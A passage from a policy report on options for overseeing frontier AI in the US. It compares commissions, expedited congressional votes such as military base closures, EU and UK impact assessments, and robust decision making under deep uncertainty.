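| Nearing implementation | 13.4% | 28% | 28% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| On track | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Limited progress | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11% |
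| Significant barriers | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A recommendation counts as implemented if Congress has passed it in a law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken "other definitive action". It counts as nearing implementation if it is partly in force or in a bill or order with a clear path to approval. "On track" may mean only that officials or legislators are considering it. These categories measure what the government has formally done, so a high score does not mean there were fewer successful attacks.

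By 2024, the government had fully implemented only 39 of the 82 recommendations. The usual claim that it had implemented or was implementing more than three-quarters of them is correct if it combines the top two categories, which came to 79 percent. In 2025, the number fully implemented fell to 29 and the combined share to about 70 percent. Rundle wrote that the figure had "slipped slightly", which understates the loss of about a quarter of the completed recommendations.

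The commission wanted to strengthen a center that combined intelligence on cyber threats, and the Biden administration reestablished it. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the center would close. The closure ended monthly secret briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. The commission also wanted a stronger Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defense. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17 percent and its workforce by about a third, but a House committee approved a budget cut of 5 percent.

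People who made the commission's recommendations are also judging whether the government followed them. Mark Montgomery was the commission's executive director, and King advises the project. They have an obvious reason to be generous, and the text of their 2025 report is too generous in one place. Ma and Montgomery wrote that the government had implemented, or nearly implemented, more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, a total that includes those in later papers, but their own chart shows 79 of 116, or 68 percent.

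They did report the decline, though. Anyone can check whether Congress passed a law or an agency closed, so the "implemented" row is more reliable than the two below it, which depend on guesses about what will pass. Someone still has to decide how large a budget cut must be before a recommendation no longer counts as implemented. CSC 2.0 was also campaigning to restore the money in 2025, so a bleak report helped its case.

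By Jordan Tama's rules, the commission should have had little influence, because Congress gave it a broad mandate and no disaster had prompted its creation. According to Rovner, King described its purpose as "the 9/11 Commission without 9/11". In 2022, just after Tama's two-year limit, the government had fully implemented 31 percent of the commission's recommendations and nearly implemented another 28 percent. These figures do not match Tama's measure exactly, but they suggest that a well-organized commission can get results without a catastrophe.

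Keeping those results is harder. The law still provides for a national cyber director, but the director's influence depends on the president. Sean Cairncross, the third director, helped carry out the June 2026 order on testing frontier models. Trump removed him in November, and an unnamed source in the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* said he lacked the credentials for the job. Matishak (2026) reported in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* that the president plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling in until the Senate confirms her.

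The government may also be reversing some of the cuts to CISA. According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), a White House official said on November 25 that the agency was dropping limits on hiring and planned to add 200 "mission-critical" staff, then at least 400 more. Days earlier, senators had questioned Trump's nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

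### Why such a commission cannot regulate

A cross-branch commission can study a problem and recommend a law, but it cannot regulate anyone. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes laws and the executive branch carries them out. Refusing a company a license or fining it for breaking a rule carries out a law, so members of Congress cannot do either. The Constitution also bars anyone holding a federal office from serving in Congress.

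The Supreme Court applied the principle in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders appointed four of the six voting members. The court held that a commission with members chosen that way could gather information, much as a congressional committee does, but could not write binding rules or enforce the law. The limit therefore applies to legislators and also to private citizens whom Congress appoints.

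When Congress handed Washington's two main airports to a regional authority in the 1980s, it required a review board of nine members of Congress who could veto the authority's major decisions. The Supreme Court struck the board down in 1991. The justices reasoned that agents of Congress could not use the veto if it was executive power, and that if it was legislative power, Congress had to pass a bill through both chambers and send it to the president.

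Giving legislators seats without votes might not solve the problem. The Federal Election Commission kept two non-voting seats for officers of Congress after 1976, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that these seats were unconstitutional because non-voting members can still influence decisions.

The limit comes from the American separation of powers. In Britain and Australia, ministers normally sit in Parliament, so the same people can help pass a law and then run the department that enforces it.

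A cross-branch commission on frontier AI could still write the bill for a licensing agency, and its members from Congress could introduce it and vote for it, but they could not run the agency while serving in Congress. The Constitution also bars legislators from taking a federal post created during their current term until that term ends, even if they resign.

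## Rules that force a vote on the recommendation

Congress can ignore even a finished bill from a commission. It can also pass the popular parts and drop the ones that would take money or power from somebody, which may be worse than doing nothing. For example, if a bill frees AI companies from state laws in return for compulsory audits, an amendment could remove the audits and still free the companies from state laws.

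One remedy is an expedited procedure, a rule that brings a recommendation to a vote by a deadline, usually without amendment. Congress used such a rule to close military bases between 1988 and 2005. According to Huston and Nuschler's *Social Security* (2022), Senator Mitt Romney and Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, proposed a similar rule in 2021 for Social Security and other programs whose trust funds were running low.

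### How Congress closed military bases

In 1977 Congress required the Defense Department to complete long studies before closing any large domestic base, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. The law effectively stopped such closures for a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. In 1988 Congress and the department agreed on a way around the law, called Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC. (Realigning a base means moving some of its units or jobs elsewhere.) There have been five rounds, and *Military Bases* (2013), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the last one ran.

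The Defense Department published eight criteria in February 2004, after inviting public comment. Four concerned military value, and the law gave those priority over savings, local economies and the environment. The department also had to plan the size of its forces for the next 20 years. It did not publish its list of bases until May 2005, so anyone who wanted to change the criteria to save a particular base had to try before knowing whether it was on the list.

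The secretary of defense sent 222 recommendations to an independent nine-member commission, which had about four months to review them and held public hearings. The commission could change a recommendation only if the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria or the force plan. It rejected 13 recommendations outright, added five of its own and kept the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine open, though the Navy had wanted to close it.

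President George W. Bush could approve the commission's list or send it back for revision, but he could not remove a base from it. If he had not approved the list by a fixed date, the round would have ended. He approved all 182 recommendations a week after receiving them.

Congress then had 45 days to reject the whole list, and if it did nothing, the closures went ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) explains how the law kept opponents and supporters from stalling. Any member could introduce a resolution of disapproval, but the law fixed its wording. If the armed services committee had not acted within 20 days, the resolution went to the full chamber automatically. Each chamber could debate it for up to two hours and could not amend it. A president who had just approved the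 list would probably veto the resolution, so in practice opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers.

The House rejected disapproval resolutions by 381 to 43 in 1989, 364 to 60 in 1991, 343 to 75 in 1995 and 324 to 85 in 2005. The Senate rejected one by 83 to 12 in 1993.

These rules bind Congress less tightly than they seem to, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedure, and a majority can drop an expedited procedure it no longer wants. The House changed the timetable in 1989 by unanimous consent. In 2005 it allowed only the majority leader, or someone he chose, to call up the resolution.

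### What the closures saved

GAO's 2013 report gives these counts for each round.

| Round | Major closures | Major realignments | Minor closures and realignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 4 | 23 |
| 1991 | 26 | 17 | 32 |
| 1993 | 28 | 12 | 123 |
| 1995 | 27 | 22 | 57 |
| 2005 | 24 | 24 | 765 |

The Defense Department had no consistent definition of a "major" base in the early rounds, so the counts are approximate.

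The department estimated that the first four rounds had saved $28.9 billion, after costs, by the end of fiscal 2003 and would save about $7 billion a year from then on. In *Military Base Closures* (2005), GAO called the savings substantial but the estimates imprecise, because the armed services had not updated them regularly and had left out some costs, including $1.9 billion in redevelopment aid. GAO had made a similar complaint in 1998, finding that "data on actual savings does not exist", according to Government Executive's *GAO questions base closure savings* (1998).

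The 2005 round did much worse against its forecast. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) compared the commission's estimates with the department's later figures:

| | Forecast in 2005 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Yearly savings | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Net value over 20 years | $35.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Recommendations that would lose money over 20 years | 30 of 182 | 75 of 182 |

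Costs rose by 67 percent, or 53 percent after inflation. (The Congressional Research Service wrote that the savings estimates were too high by as much as 67 percent, but that is GAO's figure for costs.)

Most of the overrun came from construction that the first estimates had left out or understated. Officials had counted a new building for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, as ordinary office space, but it had to be a secure facility. Secrecy made such mistakes more likely. Defense officials told GAO that analysts struggled to get details about each base because they had to keep the possible closures secret.

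The commission also attached conditions to some recommendations, so what happened to a base could depend on events after Congress could no longer object. In *Military Bases* (2018), GAO found that the department had generally not measured whether the round met its goals.

### Why the procedure worked for bases

Closing a base hurts one district badly and saves taxpayers elsewhere a little money. Members of Congress therefore fight hard for their own bases, and colleagues with bases of their own have a reason to help them. A single list removes that reason, because once it is final, most members know their own bases are safe and have nothing to gain by reopening it. In 1993 Dianne Feinstein of California sponsored the Senate resolution to disapprove the list. Her state was about to lose bases including the Mare Island shipyard and the Alameda naval air station, but few senators from other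 states had any reason to join her.

The default also helped, because nobody had to vote for the closures. A member could vote against the list, tell angry constituents so, and still see the closures go ahead.

The two features would not have been enough without broad agreement in Congress that the country had too many bases. The first four rounds took place as the Cold War ended and defense budgets fell, and they focused on getting rid of surplus property. Bases are also similar enough for officials to rank them by the same criteria.

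The 2005 round is a partial test of this explanation. Defense budgets were growing, and the secretary of defense wanted to reorganize the forces and make the services share facilities as well as save money. Congress let the list take effect on schedule, but the goals were less clear and the savings were disappointing. The department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017. By 2017, it considered 19 percent of its infrastructure surplus. Congress refused and repeatedly put bans on a new round in its defense bills. An expedited procedure can put a confused plan into effect as easily as a clear one, and legislators who regret the result may refuse to use it again.

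### The Social Security deal of 1983

The 1983 rescue of Social Security, the federal pension program, involved no expedited procedure, and the commission nearly failed. Even so, people often cite the rescue as proof that a commission can settle a bitter dispute.

President Ronald Reagan created the commission in December 1981, with the economist Alan Greenspan as chairman. Reagan, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each chose five of its 15 members. By April 1982, forecasts showed that Social Security would be unable to pay full benefits from mid-1983. Huston and Nuschler found that the commission still had not agreed on a plan at its last formal meeting, in December. Its members had agreed on the size of the shortfall, but Democrats resisted benefit cuts and Republicans resisted tax increases.

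A few members then began meeting White House officials in private, sometimes at the home of Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker. The talks started less than two weeks before the commission was due to close, according to *Beware of Commissions Bearing Gifts* (Bethell, 2009). Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security, negotiated for the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill. Reagan and O'Neill followed every step but committed themselves only on the last day. Philip Wallach, quoted by Claremont McKenna College, says the negotiators excluded hardliners on both sides, including Claude Pepper, a Democratic congressman from Florida. Pepper endorsed the deal anyway, along with 11 other members.

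Congress then amended the package freely. The deal closed about two-thirds of the long-term shortfall, and the House voted 228 to 202 to help close the rest by gradually raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67. The Senate adopted 49 amendments. A ban on amendments would have kept out the higher retirement age, one of the law's best-known provisions.

In *The Greenspan Commission*, Ball called using the commission as a model "laughable if it were not so dangerous". He gave much of the credit to flexible negotiators and the threat of insolvency. He had a reason to play down the commission's part because he had led the talks, but the December meeting produced nothing, which supports his account.

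### Simpson–Bowles and the missing votes

In December 2009 Senators Kent Conrad and Judd Gregg proposed an 18-member commission on the federal deficit. If 14 members agreed on a plan, both chambers of Congress would have to vote yes or no on it. The bill died in a filibuster, the Senate practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Obama's Fiscal Commission Report*. President Barack Obama then created a similar commission by executive order with the same 14-vote threshold, but an executive order cannot require Congress to vote.

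The plan by the commission's chairmen, Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, won 11 votes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Debt Commission Fails to Send Plan to Congress* (2010). *Around the Halls*, by Galston, Rauch and colleagues, also counts 11 in favor, with seven against, but the Social Security Administration gives 12 in favor. Congress could still take up individual proposals, but Fox News' *Deficit Commission Report Fails to Advance to Congress* reported that the result virtually ruled out a vote on the whole package.

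The rule that Conrad and Gregg wanted would not have saved this plan, since 11 votes would have fallen short of their threshold too. It might even have made agreement harder, because members risk more when their votes can force Congress to act than when they only endorse a report. A simple-majority rule would have sent the plan to Congress, but with seven of the 18 members opposed. Unlike in 1983, no benefit payments were about to stop, so the members were under less pressure to agree.

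### Would a forced vote suit AI oversight?

Frontier AI has few of the features that made base closures manageable. Members of Congress do not agree on what oversight is for. Some mainly fear a catastrophe, some fear losing to China, and others want to protect the laws their states have already passed. The base commission could compare bases by their military value. No similar scale exists for comparing a licensing agency with lawsuits brought after harm occurs, so a commission that had to choose between them would also be choosing the goal of oversight.

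AI oversight also distributes losses differently than base closures did. A list of base closures didn't affect most districts, while preempting state AI laws affects every state that has one or wants one. Licensing would affect few companies, but they are rich enough to lobby every member of Congress.

The default would also be harder to copy. Congress could let base closures proceed without a further vote because the government already ran the bases. It would probably have to vote to give a licensing agency new powers, since courts might object if a commission's plan became law without a vote. An AI version would therefore look more like the Conrad–Gregg proposal, with a guaranteed vote and no change if the plan lost. That default would favor one of the rival strategies, because rejecting every package would leave oversight to existing agencies and courts.

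There is still a good case for a forced vote between whole packages. It would keep bargains intact, such as audits in exchange for preemption, and put every member's choice on record. It would also deal with a problem faced by George W. Bush's 2001 commission on Social Security, which unanimously approved a report with three alternative plans. Congress acted on none of them. An AI commission's report could easily end the same way if it offered several well-argued packages without a rule for choosing.

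However, voting on three or more packages creates a problem that a single list of bases does not. Suppose Congress consists of three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a catastrophe most | Licensing | Self-regulatory organization | Existing agencies |
| Wants flexible rules | Self-regulatory organization | Existing agencies | Licensing |
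| Distrusts an industry-funded judge | Existing agencies | Licensing | Self-regulatory organization |

Licensing beats the self-regulatory organization by two groups to one. The self-regulatory organization beats existing agencies by the same margin, and existing agencies beat licensing. If Congress votes on two packages first and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Congress could draw lots for the order to reduce the temptation to manipulate it, but that would leave the choice partly to chance.

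The main democratic objection is that a ban on amendments lets unelected people set the agenda. Altman, Blouin and colleagues (2023), who worked for the 1983 commission or its members, want Congress to deal with Social Security itself, "in the sunshine", instead of creating another commission. Their objection applies with more force to AI. The base commission had to follow criteria fixed in law, while an AI commission could decide which strategies Congress was allowed to consider and vote on.

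Supporters can reply that Congress would have chosen the rule itself and could set it aside at any time. They can also put legislators on the commission, as Obama did when he reserved 12 of 18 seats for them. These answers help, but ordinary members would still have to vote on a recommendation that a small group had written, perhaps in private.

Congress could answer much of the objection by voting on the goals and criteria first, under its ordinary rules, and saving the expedited procedure for the packages. If it could not agree on the goals, it would find out before a commission had spent a year or two on a recommendation. It could also start with a smaller question, such as how much money and staff to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Both OpenAI's blueprint and the original Obernolte–Trahan draft depend on CAISI, and members who disagree about licensing might still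 agree that the center needs enough people to do its work.

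## Written comparison of options: impact assessments for AI law

Before a legislature can vote on criteria, someone has to write them down and show how well each package meets them. Most governments give that job to officials, who write an options appraisal. This document compares policy options, including doing nothing, against stated criteria, and its official form is the impact assessment. Usually one department writes all of it, so nobody is assigned to argue for the options the department dislikes.

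Officials first define the problem and describe the baseline, which is what would probably happen without a new policy. For frontier AI in the United States, the baseline would include existing voluntary reviews and state laws, so an incident report that California already requires would not count as a new cost. Officials then set out the options and the criteria for judging them. They estimate what each option would cost and achieve compared with the baseline, and name the one they prefer. In the stricter systems, a separate body checks the draft assessment before ministers decide.

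### The Commission's five options

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* for the AI Act is one of the fullest official comparisons of ways to regulate AI. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, published it with the proposed act in April 2021.

Under its baseline, the EU would keep revising its general product safety laws and encourage companies to follow voluntary principles. Officials expected rights violations to increase and member states to pass conflicting laws. They also doubted forecasts that the European AI market would reach €32 billion to €66 billion by 2025, because a public backlash could stop sales. IBM, for example, stopped selling facial recognition systems in 2020 after complaints of discrimination.

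The Commission compared five options with this baseline. The costs below are its estimates of the most that companies would pay by 2025.

| Option | How it would work | Cost of complying | Cost of proving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Companies choose whether to join, but must follow the rules once they do | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| 2. Sector by sector | Separate laws for particular uses as problems appear | Not estimated | Not estimated |
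| 3. High-risk rules | One binding law for uses on a high-risk list | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. High-risk rules plus codes | Option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else | As option 3, plus voluntary spending that could bring the total to €3 billion | Slightly above €100 million |
| 4. Rules for all AI | The duties of option 3 for every system | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

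Options 3, 3+ and 4 would impose the same duties on data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. They would also ban a few practices, such as social scoring. Most companies with high-risk systems would check their own compliance. Outside inspectors would examine only systems that identify people at a distance in public places and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

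The cost estimates depend on several assumptions. Officials put the cost of the data, record-keeping and information duties at a little over €10,000 per system. They assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. They also assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop, and reported the added cost as 4 to 5 percent of that, although the correct range is 3.5 to 4.1 percent. They applied their percentage to a market of €65 billion and got about €3 billion. They guessed that 5 to 15 percent of systems would be high-risk, although legislators had not yet settled which systems would count.

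A reader can change any of these assumptions and recalculate the cost. For instance, if 30 percent of systems were high-risk, option 3 would cost around €900 million. Solarium's audience in 1953 could not have checked the teams' budgets this way from the presentations alone.

### How option 3+ won

The Commission judged the options on how well they met four objectives, and then on efficiency, consistency with other EU policy and proportionality. The table gives its verdicts, with "better" meaning better than the baseline.

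| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3+ | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that respect rights | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| A single European market | Partly better | Partly better | Better | Much better | Better |
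| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistent with other policy | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission chose option 3+. It had scored option 4 higher on safety and enforcement, but officials thought that option would impose costs on many harmless systems for little benefit. That is a reasonable judgment, and the table shows what the Commission gave up. But because the Commission gave the criteria no weights, readers can't tell how much extra safety would have justified the extra cost.

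Option 3+ beat option 3 on only one criterion, the single market, and the reasoning for that is weak. Officials rated the voluntary label lower because they could not tell how many companies would use it. They were equally unsure how many would adopt codes of conduct, yet they expected the codes to raise trust significantly. Option 3+ is safer than a label alone because it includes binding rules, but those rules do not make companies more likely to adopt the codes.

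Officials also used the baseline differently for costs and benefits. They calculated costs as if no member state would legislate, but counted avoiding clashing national laws as a benefit. If national laws were coming anyway, companies would have faced some of those costs without the AI Act.

### Two opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel, reviews impact assessments drafted by other departments. According to the Board, officials who receive a negative opinion must revise and resubmit the draft before the proposal can proceed.

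The Regulatory Scrutiny Board discussed the draft impact assessment for the AI law on December 16, 2020, and rejected it. The board found that officials had described the legal form of each option but not enough of its content, had not presented a complete set of options, and had not explained why they discarded some (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). It wanted alternatives for the banned practices, the high-risk list and the duties, because "policy makers need to be informed about" such choices. It also asked how the proposal fitted with a planned law on liability, and whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market.

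Officials sent a new draft on February 23, 2021, and the board gave a positive opinion in March. The rejection led to several additions in the published assessment. It lists discarded alternatives, including a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places and outside inspection of every high-risk system. It also explains the liability plans at length and includes indicators for judging whether the law works, which the board had also requested.

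Even in its positive opinion, the board complained that officials had not clearly justified their cost figures or given their sources. The attached summary estimated the costs of compliance but did not put a value on the main benefits. It marked "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", and greater trust as not directly quantifiable. The efficiency test, which was supposed to compare costs with benefits, had figures only for the costs.

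The board rejected another assessment in the same year as the AI draft. In October 2021 it gave a negative opinion on the assessment for the Data Act, partly because the design of the options was again unclear, according to Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a negative opinion* (2021).

### The missing options for general-purpose models

None of the five options included duties for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk AI were based on a system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. But people can use a general-purpose model for many different tasks, and its developer may not know what customers will build with it.

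The gap became more obvious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU's governments and the European Parliament, which negotiate the final text of EU laws, added duties for general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023. Providers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report accidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

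The EU's main rules for frontier AI were added after the 2021 comparison, which therefore contains little about them. The comparison used an average system cost of €170,000, while a frontier model can cost many millions. Officials never compared the added duties with licensing, an industry-funded regulator or a higher threshold.

The EU's duty to compare options for its AI Act was weakest after 2021, when the law changed most. Under a 2016 agreement, the European Parliament and the member states' governments assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. This is a more serious problem than the failure of the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment to predict ChatGPT, for which it would be unfair to blame the Commission.

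### The Digital Omnibus dispute

The AI Act took effect in August 2024, with its duties applying in stages. The European Commission proposed amending it on November 19, 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had started to apply. The proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was part of a larger package meant to simplify digital laws.

Under the proposal, high-risk rules due in August 2026 would instead apply once technical standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI. Providers would no longer have to register a system on the high-risk list if they judged it harmless because its task was narrow. The proposal would also affect some frontier companies, because the EU's AI Office would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose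 model from the same provider.

The European Commission did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when a proposal is likely to have major effects or when the Commission has a choice between alternative options. The two digital proposals came instead with a staff working document, a less formal analysis.

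The Commission claimed savings of up to €429.5 million a year, about half of them from dropping the staff training duty. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million. The published components add up to the headline total only if the delay saves the maximum, and to about €293 million if it saves the minimum. A delay also stops saving money once the rules apply, so it is odd to count it as a yearly saving.

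AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, rejected the claim that the changes were merely technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* also described substantive changes made without a proper assessment. ECNL, which supports civil society organizations, objected in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had invited mainly companies to its "reality check" consultation meetings. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained of weak evidence and a rushed timeline.

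The Commission had some reason to hurry, because member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law and standards were not ready. Companies could have faced binding duties in August 2026 without knowing how to meet them. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU lawmakers, supported tying the deadlines to the standards. According to the staff document, some compliance costs could also be higher than the 2021 assessment estimated.

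The old assessment seems to have been wrong about costs, which could be an argument for a new one. The Commission also had alternatives. An industry association wanted fixed dates instead of dates tied to standards, and the Economic and Social Committee wanted companies to notify authorities when they classified a system as low-risk. "Technical" is a fair description of the proposal's single application form for inspection bodies, but not of ending a duty to train staff or to register a system.

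A related case suggests that the critics were doing more than defending rules they liked. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three other proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, including one to relax sustainability rules for companies. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that she found maladministration, partly because the Commission had not properly justified the urgency or recorded why it skipped normal steps. Her finding did not cover the AI proposal. The Commission accepted that it should record and explain such exemptions.

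Negotiators agreed on a final text on May 7, 2026, and Parliament adopted it in June. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) called the result a rollback of safeguards before they had applied. Raposo thinks the AI Act overregulates, and her *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real because they only gave Brussels more time. A comparison of options could have shown how much protection each change removed and how much money it saved, though it would not have reconciled these two critics.

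### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia consulted the public on its options before choosing one. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a consultation paper, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. It proposed ten duties, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. The department therefore considered something close to frontier AI from the start, unlike the Commission's officials in 2021.

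The paper offered three ways to make the guardrails binding:

- The government could add them to existing laws, one area at a time. Companies would deal with regulators they already knew, but gaps between the laws could remain.
- A framework law could define the terms and duties once, while existing regulators enforced them. Parliament would still have to amend many other laws.
- A single AI act could cover the whole economy, perhaps with a new regulator. It would close more gaps but might duplicate existing rules.

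In their responses, many business and technology groups preferred to work through existing laws, and some questioned whether mandatory guardrails were needed. Consumer, human rights and AI safety groups were more likely to want a single act. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had checked existing laws for gaps.

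The government then chose an approach outside the three options. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators instead of mandatory guardrails, and provided A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to study the technology and advise regulators.

The consultation may still have influenced the government by showing how strongly people disagreed. But its three options differed mainly in which laws would contain the guardrails. The scrutiny board had criticized the Commission's first draft for a similar focus on legal form. All three options made the guardrails compulsory. Respondents could object to that, but they had no detailed voluntary option to compare with the others, and the government ended up closest to a voluntary approach.

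The impact assessment that accompanied the United Kingdom's March 2023 white paper on AI compared four options. Under the first, the UK would change nothing while the EU went ahead with its AI Act. Under the second, existing regulators would follow advisory principles on matters such as safety and fairness. The third, which the government preferred, would add a legal duty to take account of those principles and a central team to coordinate the regulators. The fourth would create a single AI regulator with binding requirements similar to the EU's.

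The government only partly carried out its preferred option. In the white paper, it postponed the legal duty until Parliament had time for it, so regulators began with principles they were free to set aside. In effect, the government combined the advisory principles of the second option with the central team of the third.

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a bill to do so. Britain still relies mainly on its existing regulators, while the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. The 2023 assessment offers little help in deciding whether that cooperation should become compulsory, because none of its four options covered the question.

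### How much an assessment can settle

Researchers have found that impact assessments vary widely in quality. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley scored 74 American analyses from three presidencies and found that many lacked basic information, such as the net benefits or a discussion of alternatives. In *An Evaluation of the Quality of Impact Assessment in the European Union* (2008), Cecot, Hahn, Renda and colleagues found that European assessments tended to be better when the proposal was expected to cost more, which is somewhat reassuring for a law as large as the AI Act. Both studies scored only the documents, and a government can still use a complete assessment to support a bad decision.

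Fewer studies have checked whether the forecasts were accurate. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted costs with later evidence for 28 rules. The predictions were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three, partly because some rules reached fewer companies than expected. The AI Act may be an exception if the Commission's later doubts about its costs are right.

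Timing is a more basic problem. Carrigan and Shapiro (2017), in *What's Wrong with the Back of the Envelope?*, argued that American agencies often finish their detailed analyses too late to affect the choice. They recommended simpler comparisons of more options at an earlier stage. The AI Act fits their description fairly well. In 2020, before the assessment, the Commission published a white paper favoring binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary measures for the rest. In the assessment's introduction, the Commission already said it "will adopt" a legal framework. An official who wrote that option 2 was best would have contradicted the Commission's published plan.

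Defenders can answer that a late assessment is still useful because it makes officials write down their assumptions, which opponents can then attack. The scrutiny board did not change the Commission's mind about regulating, but it did get the Commission to disclose the options it had discarded and explain the costs more clearly. The white paper had also drawn comments from more than 1,250 people and organizations, so the Commission had not formed its preference in private. The people who lost the argument over the Digital Omnibus had wanted an assessment, so they probably thought assessments do more than make decisions look justified.

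This is a good argument for using impact assessments to check a government that knows what it wants, but a weaker one for using them to choose between options, because the department that writes up every option may already have publicly rejected some of them.

The method is particularly hard to apply to rare catastrophes because the result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is assumed to be. Suppose a licensing agency would cost €500 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would cause €1 trillion in damage. The agency pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000 (€500 million divided by €1 trillion). If the yearly chance without the agency is one in 500 and the agency halves it, the expected benefit is €1 billion a year, twice the cost. If the chance is one in 10,000, halving it is worth only €50 million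 a year, a tenth of the cost.

Officials can estimate such odds for car accidents from past records. No such record exists for disasters caused by frontier AI, so officials can't tell whether the odds are one in 500 or one in 10,000, and informed people disagree by more than that. The Commission put no monetary value on the benefit, which avoids a made-up number, but readers may then give too much weight to the costs, which do have numbers. Publishing the break-even point is more honest, because it shows a minister what he would have to believe to choose the agency. He must still decide whether he believes it, unless he uses a method that can compare strategies without agreed odds.

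## Comparing strategies when the odds are unknown

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to calculate each strategy's expected value. An analyst multiplies what the strategy would yield in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adds up the results. There is no past record of disasters caused by frontier AI, so the probabilities assigned to them are only opinions.

Averaging a panel's estimates doesn't help much. If half of the panel puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent and the other half at 45 percent, the average is 25 percent, which no member believes. Inviting two more pessimists would also have raised the average.

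*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, uses the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely each outcome is or how much each outcome matters. Frontier AI probably meets all three conditions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method called robust decision making at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Analysts who use it start with the strategies, look for the futures in which each one would fail, and consider the odds only at the end.

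### How robust decision making works

Lempert and his colleague David Groves tried the method on the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles. They reported the results in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change* (2010). The method has five steps:

1. Analysts list the strategies. The water agency already had a plan, and the analysts added variants with more water recycling, groundwater storage and conservation.
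2. They generate many futures by combining different values of whatever is uncertain. For the agency, this included future rainfall, the supply of imported water and how much rain would soak into the ground. Nobody has to say how likely each combination is.
3. A computer model scores every strategy in every future. The agency's score was the cost of providing water plus the cost of any shortages.
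4. The analysts decide what counts as failure and search for the conditions that the failures share. The existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imports more than expected and less rain reached the groundwater.
5. They revise the strategies to deal with those conditions and run the test again.

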